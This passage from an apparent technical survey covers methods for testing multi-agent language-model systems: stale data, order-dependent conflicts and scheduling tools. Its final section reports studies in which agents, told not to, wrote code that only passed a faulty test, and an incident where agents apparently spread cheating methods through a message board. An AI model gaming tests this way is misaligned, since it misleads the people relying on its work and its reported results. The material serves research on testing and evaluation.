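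In the TLA+ paper, Khan measured more directly whether outdated information changes what an agent does. For each case of stale generation, Khan gave the agent the new value instead of the old one and checked whether its decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer agent that could also read the original support ticket, and in none of 100 for an editor agent that wrote a definition without needing the old text. A language model judged the engineer's and editor's answers, so those two figures are less certain.

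Yang and colleagues argue that many failures developers blame on poor communication are conflicts over shared data. They cite "inter-agent misalignment", which makes up 36.9% of the failures in a well-known collection of multi-agent runs, and attribute it to outdated reads and inconsistent state. But when Khan ran a detector for stale generation on 600 runs from that collection, it found no cases. The detector could process only about half of the published runs, and few of those shared data in a way that made the anomaly possible. The argument therefore looks too broad for many existing systems, but much stronger for those in which agents change the same data.

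### Trying the orders systematically

CHESS systematically explores the orders in which threads can run, but no published tool seems to do the same for the actions of live language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues' tool instead uses an agent to choose the order in which a program's threads run.

The closest work is probably *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026). They took eight situations in which six simulated agents each try to move, and tested all 720 orders of the agents' requests under five rules for settling conflicts, for a total of 28,800 trials. Under the rule that carried out the moves one at a time, the same set of requests could end in as many as six different arrangements. The other four rules, which considered all the requests together, gave the same arrangement whatever the order.

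Removing the effect of order did not always make the agents more successful. One of those four rules rejected every request for a contested place. In a longer test with a doorway, 31% of agents reached their goals under that rule, compared with 90% under random priorities.

The agents in these tests followed scripts. Chen and colleagues also applied the five rules to 5,379 recorded choices by language models, but the rules made no difference because no two agents had competed for the same place. A tester should therefore check that agents conflict before paying to run them in different orders.

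Khan ran a stateless model checker on the locking code beneath the agents, not the agents themselves. When two, three and four agents each updated a shared value under a lock, the checker needed 2, 6 and 24 executions respectively to cover every case, and it found no lost updates.

A testing tool for live agents could sit between the agents and their tools, as CoAgent does. It would hold each tool call until every agent had either requested one or finished, then choose which call to let through. It would not need the model's probabilities, so it could control the order of calls even when the agents use a hosted model.

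Random scheduling should also work well here, because agents make far fewer tool calls than threads take steps. For two agents that make 20 calls each, PCT's guaranteed chance of triggering a bug of depth 2 is

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 40} = \frac{1}{80}$$

per run, so 240 runs would leave less than a 5% chance of missing it. The guarantee requires each agent's replies to depend only on the text it receives, which a tester can arrange with an open-weight model and fixed seeds. It would then cover only bugs that can occur with those seeds.

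### Agents that influence one another

Agents that share data can also copy each other's behavior, so a tester can't treat them as independent samples. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems with a faulty test and instructions not to write code just to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% wrote such code anyway.

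Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, although the file was still empty. A further experiment showed that the increase came from the instructions, which told only the teams that any code passing the tests they could see would be accepted. When single agents received the same statement and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. Without this experiment, a tester might have blamed the increase on the teammates.

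After the first round, the file showed each agent which of its teammates' solutions had been accepted, so an agent could copy one that cheated. If agents do copy each other, failure rates from teams are less precise than they look. If $n$ agents work in teams of $m$, and the correlation between teammates' failures is $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 100 teams of 16 and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,600 agents are worth about 400. If teammates always fail together, they are worth only 100, one for each team.

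Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents appear to have spread ways of cheating through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it. A tester could measure the board's influence by giving the same agents the board with its posts in some runs and an empty board in others.
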